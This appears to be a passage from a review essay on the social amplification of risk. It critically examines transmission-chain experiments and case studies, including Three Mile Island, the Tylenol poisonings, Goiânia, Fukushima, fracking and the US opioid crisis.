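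The comparison of 74% with 65% is also statistically flawed. The test used 152 degrees of freedom, which assumes that all 154 messages were independent, but each person was rewriting the previous person's message. Only the 14 chains were independent. If messages in the same chain correlated at just .2, the test statistic would fall from 2.93 to about 1.7, below the roughly 2.18 needed for significance with 14 chains. The gap between the topics may be real, but the published test greatly overstates the evidence for it.

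In other experiments, messages passed from person to person became more negative even when they weren't about a dreaded technology. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues had 92 four-person chains retell a story with good, bad and ambiguous events. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and people increasingly gave the ambiguous ones a bad meaning. The researchers had predicted that raised anxiety would make people pass on more negative content, but it did not. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) compared versions of a story that differed in one detail, using 120 three-person chains for each type of content. The analysis accounted for the links between retellings in the same chain. Stories with a negative or threatening detail survived retelling better than neutral versions.

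The advantage seems to depend partly on people having to remember and retell a story. When Acerbi only asked other people whether they would share the same stories online, negative content kept its advantage but threatening content did not. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018), in *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions*, found in online studies that Americans more often chose to pass on positive, calm stories. Chains may therefore be a better model of gossip than of social media, where passing something on takes one tap. Chains of AI systems behave differently from chains of people. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found that posts about a career change lost emotional intensity over 100 relays and that angry, anxious and disgusted ones drifted towards neutral.

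### Stress and concern

People often hear about a risk when they are already under strain. Popovic and colleagues put about half of their participants through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of two interviewers in white coats, while the others made private notes and counted silently. They then gave everyone the triclosan articles and asked them to write a message for another person. They analysed data from 141 participants.

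On a scale from 0 to 100, concern rose by 23 points in the control group and by only 11 in the stressed group. The stressed group had started slightly higher, so the final gap was smaller, with the control group at about 50 and the stressed group at about 44. In the messages stressed participants wrote, 37% of sentences were negative, against 43% in the control group. Concern rose less in people whose levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose more. Yet people who said they felt stressed at the time were more concerned about triclosan. The bodily reaction to stress, which outlasts the feeling, may turn attention away from bad news.

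The study's title overstates this result by calling it reduced social amplification. Nobody read the messages during the experiment, so it tested only one link in the chain. The control group also didn't amplify the articles by the measure used in 2015, since about 77% of the non-neutral sentences in its messages were negative, compared with about 80% in the articles. The stress came from an interview unrelated to triclosan, and Popovic and colleagues note that when the hazard itself causes the stress, as in an epidemic, people may become more alert to bad news.

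### From perceived risk to behaviour

A scare costs money only when people act on it, and an experiment on health advice from AI chatbots suggests that greater perceived risk may not lead to much action. For *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, Liu and Zhang (2026) recruited 491 people in December 2025, most of them through a Chinese research platform. Each person read one of eight descriptions of a chatbot. It began with a media text that emphasised either convenience or dangers such as wrong answers and missed warning signs. It then presented the chatbot as either a specialised medical system or a general one, and said that earlier users had found it better or worse than expected.

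The text about dangers raised perceived risk by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, the largest average effect in the study. It had no detectable average effect on people's attitude toward using the chatbot or their intention to use it. This may be partly because perceived risk was only weakly related to intention. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with a 0.16-point lower intention, so a rise of 0.8 would predict a fall of about 0.13, too little for a sample of this size to detect reliably. Most participants had also used AI for health information before, and their own experience may have influenced them more than a paragraph of warnings.

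The label and the earlier users' verdict did change intentions. Attitudes were most favourable among people who read about the dangers and then about a specialised system that had exceeded expectations. Liu and Zhang suggest that warnings made evidence of competence matter more. This is plausible, but the three-way interactions supporting it were small, and those for attitude and intention were no longer significant in some of their checks.

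The experiment covers only one step of amplification, a reader's response to a station's choice of emphasis. Its two media texts also contained different information, so the results cannot show whether participants responded to the emphasis or to the information itself. Participants never used the chatbot and reported only what they intended to do with it.

### What a chain of strangers leaves out

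In most of these experiments, a participant hears once from one stranger, cannot check the message, and loses nothing by being wrong. The chains contain no institutions, although agencies and newspapers are among the most important stations in the framework. An agency has a reputation to protect and scientists who can go back to the original data. People may also distrust it because of its history, as the British focus groups did when officials played down bird flu.

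The bias can reverse when people have real money at stake. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, Shirado, Crawford and Christakis (2020) divided 2,480 people into 108 groups and gave each person two dollars. A "disaster" might wipe out the money, but anyone could pay one dollar to escape. One person in each group knew whether the disaster would happen. Participants could signal "safe" or "danger" to four neighbours, and those who avoided the disaster earned ten cents for every other player who chose correctly.

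False reassurance spread faster than true warnings. When the disaster was real, people in most kinds of network escaped less often than people who played alone, and no kind of network improved on playing alone. A single warning influenced a neighbour more than a single "safe" signal, but people who had heard nothing were more likely to send "safe" than a warning, and each "safe" signal made the next person less likely to warn or leave. This attenuation arose where escape cost money and good news was welcome, whereas a reader of articles about triclosan loses nothing by being alarmed.

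*Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes groups that played several rounds together. When a disaster was coming, false "safe" signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds.

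## What case studies show about costs beyond the direct harm

Researchers can't close a reactor or ruin a dairy as an experiment, so they study the losses amplification causes through real events, usually one at a time. To work out how much of a loss alarm caused, they have to subtract the physical damage, the losses that would have happened anyway, and the losses from precautions that were sensible given what people knew. In the most famous cases, at least one of these deductions is large.

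### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped as steam. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the control room instruments showed the valve as closed, and that no instrument measured the water level over the core. This misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

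The roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of a chest X-ray. Together these doses add up to about 20 sieverts, which would cause about one fatal cancer at the rate radiation scientists conventionally assume. The main health effect seems to have been distress, most of it short-lived.

Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that the accident devastated the utility, brought stricter regulation, led reactors worldwide to operate less, and weakened nuclear power as a long-term source of energy. They gave no figures, and some of the claims are stronger than others.

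Much of the utility's loss was direct damage. It lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the clean-up lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Alarm better explains the delay at the undamaged reactor next door, which did not restart until 1985, according to Physics Today. But the regulator also had reason to doubt the operator, because in 1981 investigators caught some of its staff cheating in their licence examinations.

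The new regulation covered operator training, control room design and emergency planning, among other things, and the NRC says it reduced the risk to the public. The NRC is not an impartial judge of its own reforms, but they addressed real faults. The public took the accident as a sign that the operators did not understand their reactor, and for several hours the operators did not. Most of the money spent on retraining them therefore went to fixing a problem the accident revealed, and would have been worth spending even if no newspaper had reported the accident.

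The claim about nuclear power's decline is the weakest, because reactor orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident. According to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978. Electricity demand was growing more slowly, building costs had more than doubled, and construction time had risen from about seven years in 1970 towards twelve. Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?* adds that utilities later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

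Utilities didn't cancel orders much faster after the accident either. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* counts 40 cancelled orders in the four years before it and 61 in the six or so years after, about ten a year in both periods. This comparison understates the change somewhat, because utilities had fewer orders left to cancel after the accident. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* reports that utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units by 1983, after spending an estimated $10 billion on them. Public fear of Three Mile Island can't be blamed for that whole sum, because many of the projects had failed for lack of customers.

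Just before the accident, a poll found 53% in favour of more nuclear plants and 29% against. Afterwards, opponents were a majority for the first time. The accident may have made it harder for the industry to recover once demand picked up. Public worry may also have contributed to the industry's decline before the accident, since safety and environmental concerns were already lengthening construction in the 1970s. That effect would also be amplification, but this accident could not have caused it.

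The effects abroad varied by country. Sweden held a referendum in 1980, and its parliament then resolved to close all reactors by 2010, a deadline it later abandoned. France continued the largest reactor-building programme in Europe.

### Tylenol

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller. Someone had laced the capsules with cyanide after they left the factory. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made the drug, recalled about 31 million bottles at a cost of more than $100 million.

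The economist Mark Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, estimated the wider cost from share prices. The method, called an event study, uses a share's past relationship with the stock market to predict what it would have returned had nothing unusual happened:

shareholder loss = market value × (predicted return − actual return)

Damage to the Tylenol brand name is one of the few secondary impacts with a dollar estimate. Mitchell estimated that it cost Johnson & Johnson's shareholders $1.24 billion. The recall cost about 8% as much.

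It is less clear that the price measures fear. Within weeks, federal regulators required tamper-resistant packaging, and investors could foresee that every capsule maker would have to pay for it and that there could be imitators. In 1986, cyanide in capsules of Excedrin, another company's painkiller, killed two people in Washington State.

A share price is only a forecast of a company's profits. After the poisonings, Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from over a third to under a tenth, but it regained most of this within about a year, once it was sold in sealed packages. Shoppers avoided the product while they could not tell a safe bottle from a poisoned one, and returned once the seals let them do so. This looks more like caution than stigma, which is supposed to last.

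### Goiânia

The standard case of stigma comes from Goiânia, a city in central Brazil. In September 1987 two scrap collectors took the caesium source of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. A scrapyard owner bought the pieces and, charmed by the blue glow of the caesium powder, gave some to family and friends. The International Atomic Energy Agency's report, *The Radiological Accident in Goiânia* (1988), records four deaths within weeks. Officials checked about 112,000 people for radiation and found 249 contaminated, or about one in 450.

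*The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk* (Kasperson and Kasperson, 1996) describes the aftermath of the 1987 radiation accident in Goiânia, Brazil, using fieldwork by John Petterson. Within two weeks, the wholesale value of farm produce from the whole state of Goiás fell by half, although nobody ever found contamination in it. Hotels in Goiânia had vacancy rates of about 40% in a season when they were normally almost full. Bookings also fell by 30 to 40% at Caldas Novas, a hot-springs resort an hour's drive away. Hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away people from Goiânia, some pilots refused to fly them, and people in other states stoned cars with Goiás number plates. A crowd tried to stop the funeral of a six-year-old victim.

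The proposed explanation is that dramatic television coverage made people dread radiation, and that this dread led them to avoid anything associated with Goiânia. The treatment of residents is strong evidence for this. People threw stones at cars with Goiânia number plates, although the plates carried no caesium and stoning the cars was not a plausible precaution. The hotel figures from Caldas Novas also support the explanation, since the resort was well outside the contaminated area.

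The farm prices are harder to interpret. People had carried the powder around the city by hand for two weeks before anyone recognised it, and a wholesaler in São Paulo could not test a lorryload of vegetables, so buyers may have had some reason to be wary. Prices in Brazil also more than tripled during 1987, so comparing two dates requires careful adjustment for inflation, ideally using produce from a neighbouring state as a baseline. The fall was fast and large enough that it was probably real, but "half" is approximate. Prices had largely recovered after eight months, so the stigma was much shorter-lived than the word suggests.

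### Fukushima and the German exit

After an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The Japanese government has attributed one later death, from lung cancer, to radiation. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, wrote that recent changes in nuclear policy could not be understood without examining amplification. The most drastic change outside Japan was in Germany, which shut its oldest reactors within days of the accident and passed a law in the summer of 2011 to close the rest by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

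Germany had decided to give up nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. A 2002 law limited reactors to an average working life of about 32 years, which would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended those lives by an average of 12 years. The phase-out adopted after Fukushima brought the end forward by more than a decade compared with the 2010 law, but this roughly restored the end date under the 2002 law, though several reactors closed earlier than that law would have required.

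In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimate the social cost of the shutdowns at €3 to 8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost output. Some of the reactors were due to close soon under the law in force before the accident, so only part of that cost can be attributed to the accident. The pollution is still a good example of how alarm about one hazard can increase another that attracts less notice.

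Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework: A Normative Perspective on Trust?*, trace how the nuclear accident in Japan affected policy in Germany. German and Swiss newspapers focused on what the accident meant for domestic reactors, while the French and British press treated it more as a natural disaster. Elections were close, and German politicians feared losing voters' trust. The state of Baden-Württemberg voted 16 days after the tsunami. An ethics committee then promised that renewable energy could replace nuclear power easily and cheaply. Studies of public opinion found that a drop in perceived benefits reduced acceptance of nuclear power more than a rise in perceived risks did. Bearth and Siegrist could not tell whether the coverage shaped national attitudes or reflected them, though Germany's long history of antinuclear protest makes it quite likely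 that the coverage reflected them.

Bans on Japanese seafood are an even poorer measure of fear. Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima plant into the sea in August 2023, after the International Atomic Energy Agency had judged that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. China, which had bought about 87 billion yen's worth of Japanese seafood in 2022, banned all of it the day the release began. That same month, the European Union lifted its last restrictions on food from Fukushima. China reopened its market to most Japanese prefectures in June 2025 but halted imports again that November, shortly after Japan's prime minister had angered Beijing with remarks about Taiwan. There had been no comparable change in the water. The ban cost Japanese fishermen money, but its timing suggests that diplomacy mattered at least as much as radiation. The ban also makes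 it impossible to tell what Chinese shoppers would have bought.

### Trust, and what fracking did to it

Bearth and Siegrist argue that the evidence does not support what they call the "trust deficit model," the view of many writers on risk that a general collapse of public trust is to blame for such episodes. In a 2017 European survey, trust in the national government had risen or held steady in most countries. American confidence in the scientific community was stable. A 2019 Pew Research Center survey found a long decline in Americans' trust in political institutions, but not in scientists or business leaders, and people believed that trust had fallen further than it had. Bearth and Siegrist worry that officials who expect distrust become defensive and communicate worse.

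They also pointed to signs that the COVID-19 pandemic had raised trust in science. In the United States, the rise did not last. Pew found that the share of adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023, before rising slightly. The drop is substantial, but it is more consistent with their claim that trust fluctuates than with a steady collapse.

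Distrust can spread from one technology to another even without a general collapse of trust. Cox, Pidgeon and Spence (2022), in *But they told us it was safe!*, found signs of this in 2018 workshops on carbon dioxide removal in Cardiff, Norwich and rural Norfolk. Carbon dioxide removal covers techniques for taking the gas out of the air, such as spreading crushed rock that absorbs it. Participants in every group brought up fracking, the fracturing of underground rock to release natural gas, although the organisers had not mentioned it. Fracking had caused small earthquakes in Lancashire, hundreds of miles away.

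Participants complained mostly about the people involved in fracking. Experts had called it safe, and a minister had overruled the local council that refused permission for it. Drill or Drop's *Fracking fears hit public trust in climate technologies* (2021) reports that participants thought this unfair. Some mentioned fracking even when discussing techniques that involve no drilling. The evidence is suggestive at best. UKERC's *Fracking may have impacted public trust in new technologies* (2021), the project's own summary, calls the conclusions "very preliminary" because the team noticed the pattern afterwards, in workshops designed for another purpose. Participants who mentioned fracking may also have already been wary of the new techniques.

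A later study by the same group included a survey of 927 people in the UK. Cardiff University's *Attitudes towards green energy affected by fracking debate* (2023) reports that, once reminded of fracking, nearly half thought worse of deep geothermal energy, which draws heat from far below ground, while 14% thought better of hydrogen made with renewable electricity because it seemed so different from fracking. The survey asked people whether fracking had influenced their opinion, and that wording can encourage people to say yes. Reminding a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves' ratings would be a better test.

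Comparing geothermal energy with fracking is also quite reasonable, since both involve forcing fluid into deep rock, and a geothermal project probably triggered the damaging 2017 earthquake at Pohang, South Korea. UKERC's *Fracking controversy 'spills over' to other technologies* (2023) adds that most participants still accepted geothermal energy on conditions such as open management and a move away from fossil fuels. So far this ripple effect consists of attitudes, and neither study shows that a project lost money or permission because of it.

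### Opioids

In the American opioid crisis, by contrast, alarm lagged behind the direct harm. According to Ohio State University's coursebook on substance use, opioid prescriptions and opioid deaths both nearly tripled between 1991 and 2011. Drug companies marketed new painkillers misleadingly, many doctors had little training in addiction, and patients' ratings rewarded doctors who prescribed. Alarm may have been muted because the deaths happened separately, in different towns, and the drugs came from physicians.

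In *Risk Attenuation and Amplification in the U.S. Opioid Crisis*, Cantor, Bates and MacKoul traced how regulators and other public bodies handled signals of the risk. They found that the framework helped to explain the muted response before 2011, while the harm grew, but was less helpful in explaining the stronger response afterwards. To call that later response amplified, in the usual sense, they would have had to show that it exceeded the risk, which was still enormous. Opioids killed about 23,000 Americans in 2011 and about 80,000 in 2021. They therefore considered the framework more useful for organising history than for judging responses.

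They also found that the framework doesn't adequately account for money. This omission is serious here because the companies that weakened the signal were paid for every prescription. Filters and symbols can be used to describe what the companies did, but they don't explain why the companies kept doing it.

Crack cocaine offers a rough comparison with opioids. Politicians spoke of crack with far more alarm, although at the height of the campaign against it, overdoses from all drugs killed about 8,000 Americans a year, against nearly 108,000 in 2021. Crack also brought violence, which explains some of the difference in alarm, but hardly all of it. A stronger response to opioids was not automatically a better one. Prescribing fell after 2011, but many users turned to heroin and then to illicit fentanyl, and deaths kept rising. This history doesn't show how many lives an earlier alarm would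 have saved.

### Famous cases and prudent precautions

Researchers mostly choose events for case studies because the response was spectacular. They can easily find dread, heavy coverage and distrust beforehand, but they can't tell how often the same conditions lead to no such response. In 1966, part of the core melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Like the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the accident caused no known injuries, but the public hardly noticed it. Fermi 1 was a smaller reactor, and no official told anyone to leave home. Even with these differences, comparing the two accidents is a better way to find out what set off the alarm in 1979 than studying Three Mile Island more closely.

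Another recurring error is to count prudence as panic. Two days after the accident at Three Mile Island, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left. The radiation doses turned out to be tiny, but at the time engineers feared that hydrogen in the reactor vessel might explode. A family that drove to relatives for a few days was taking a sensible precaution at little expense, so its petrol and lost wages are poor evidence of overreaction.

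The costs of alarm are harder to judge in the case of Fukushima. Japanese authorities have certified more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture as related to the disaster's aftermath, far more than anyone attributes to radiation. Many of the dead were elderly evacuees. Moving people away from three failing reactors was defensible because nobody knew in the first days how much radiation would escape, although some critics count all of these as deaths from fear. But it was indefensible to move frail hospital patients for hours by bus without proper medical care, and a better-planned evacuation could have spared many of them.
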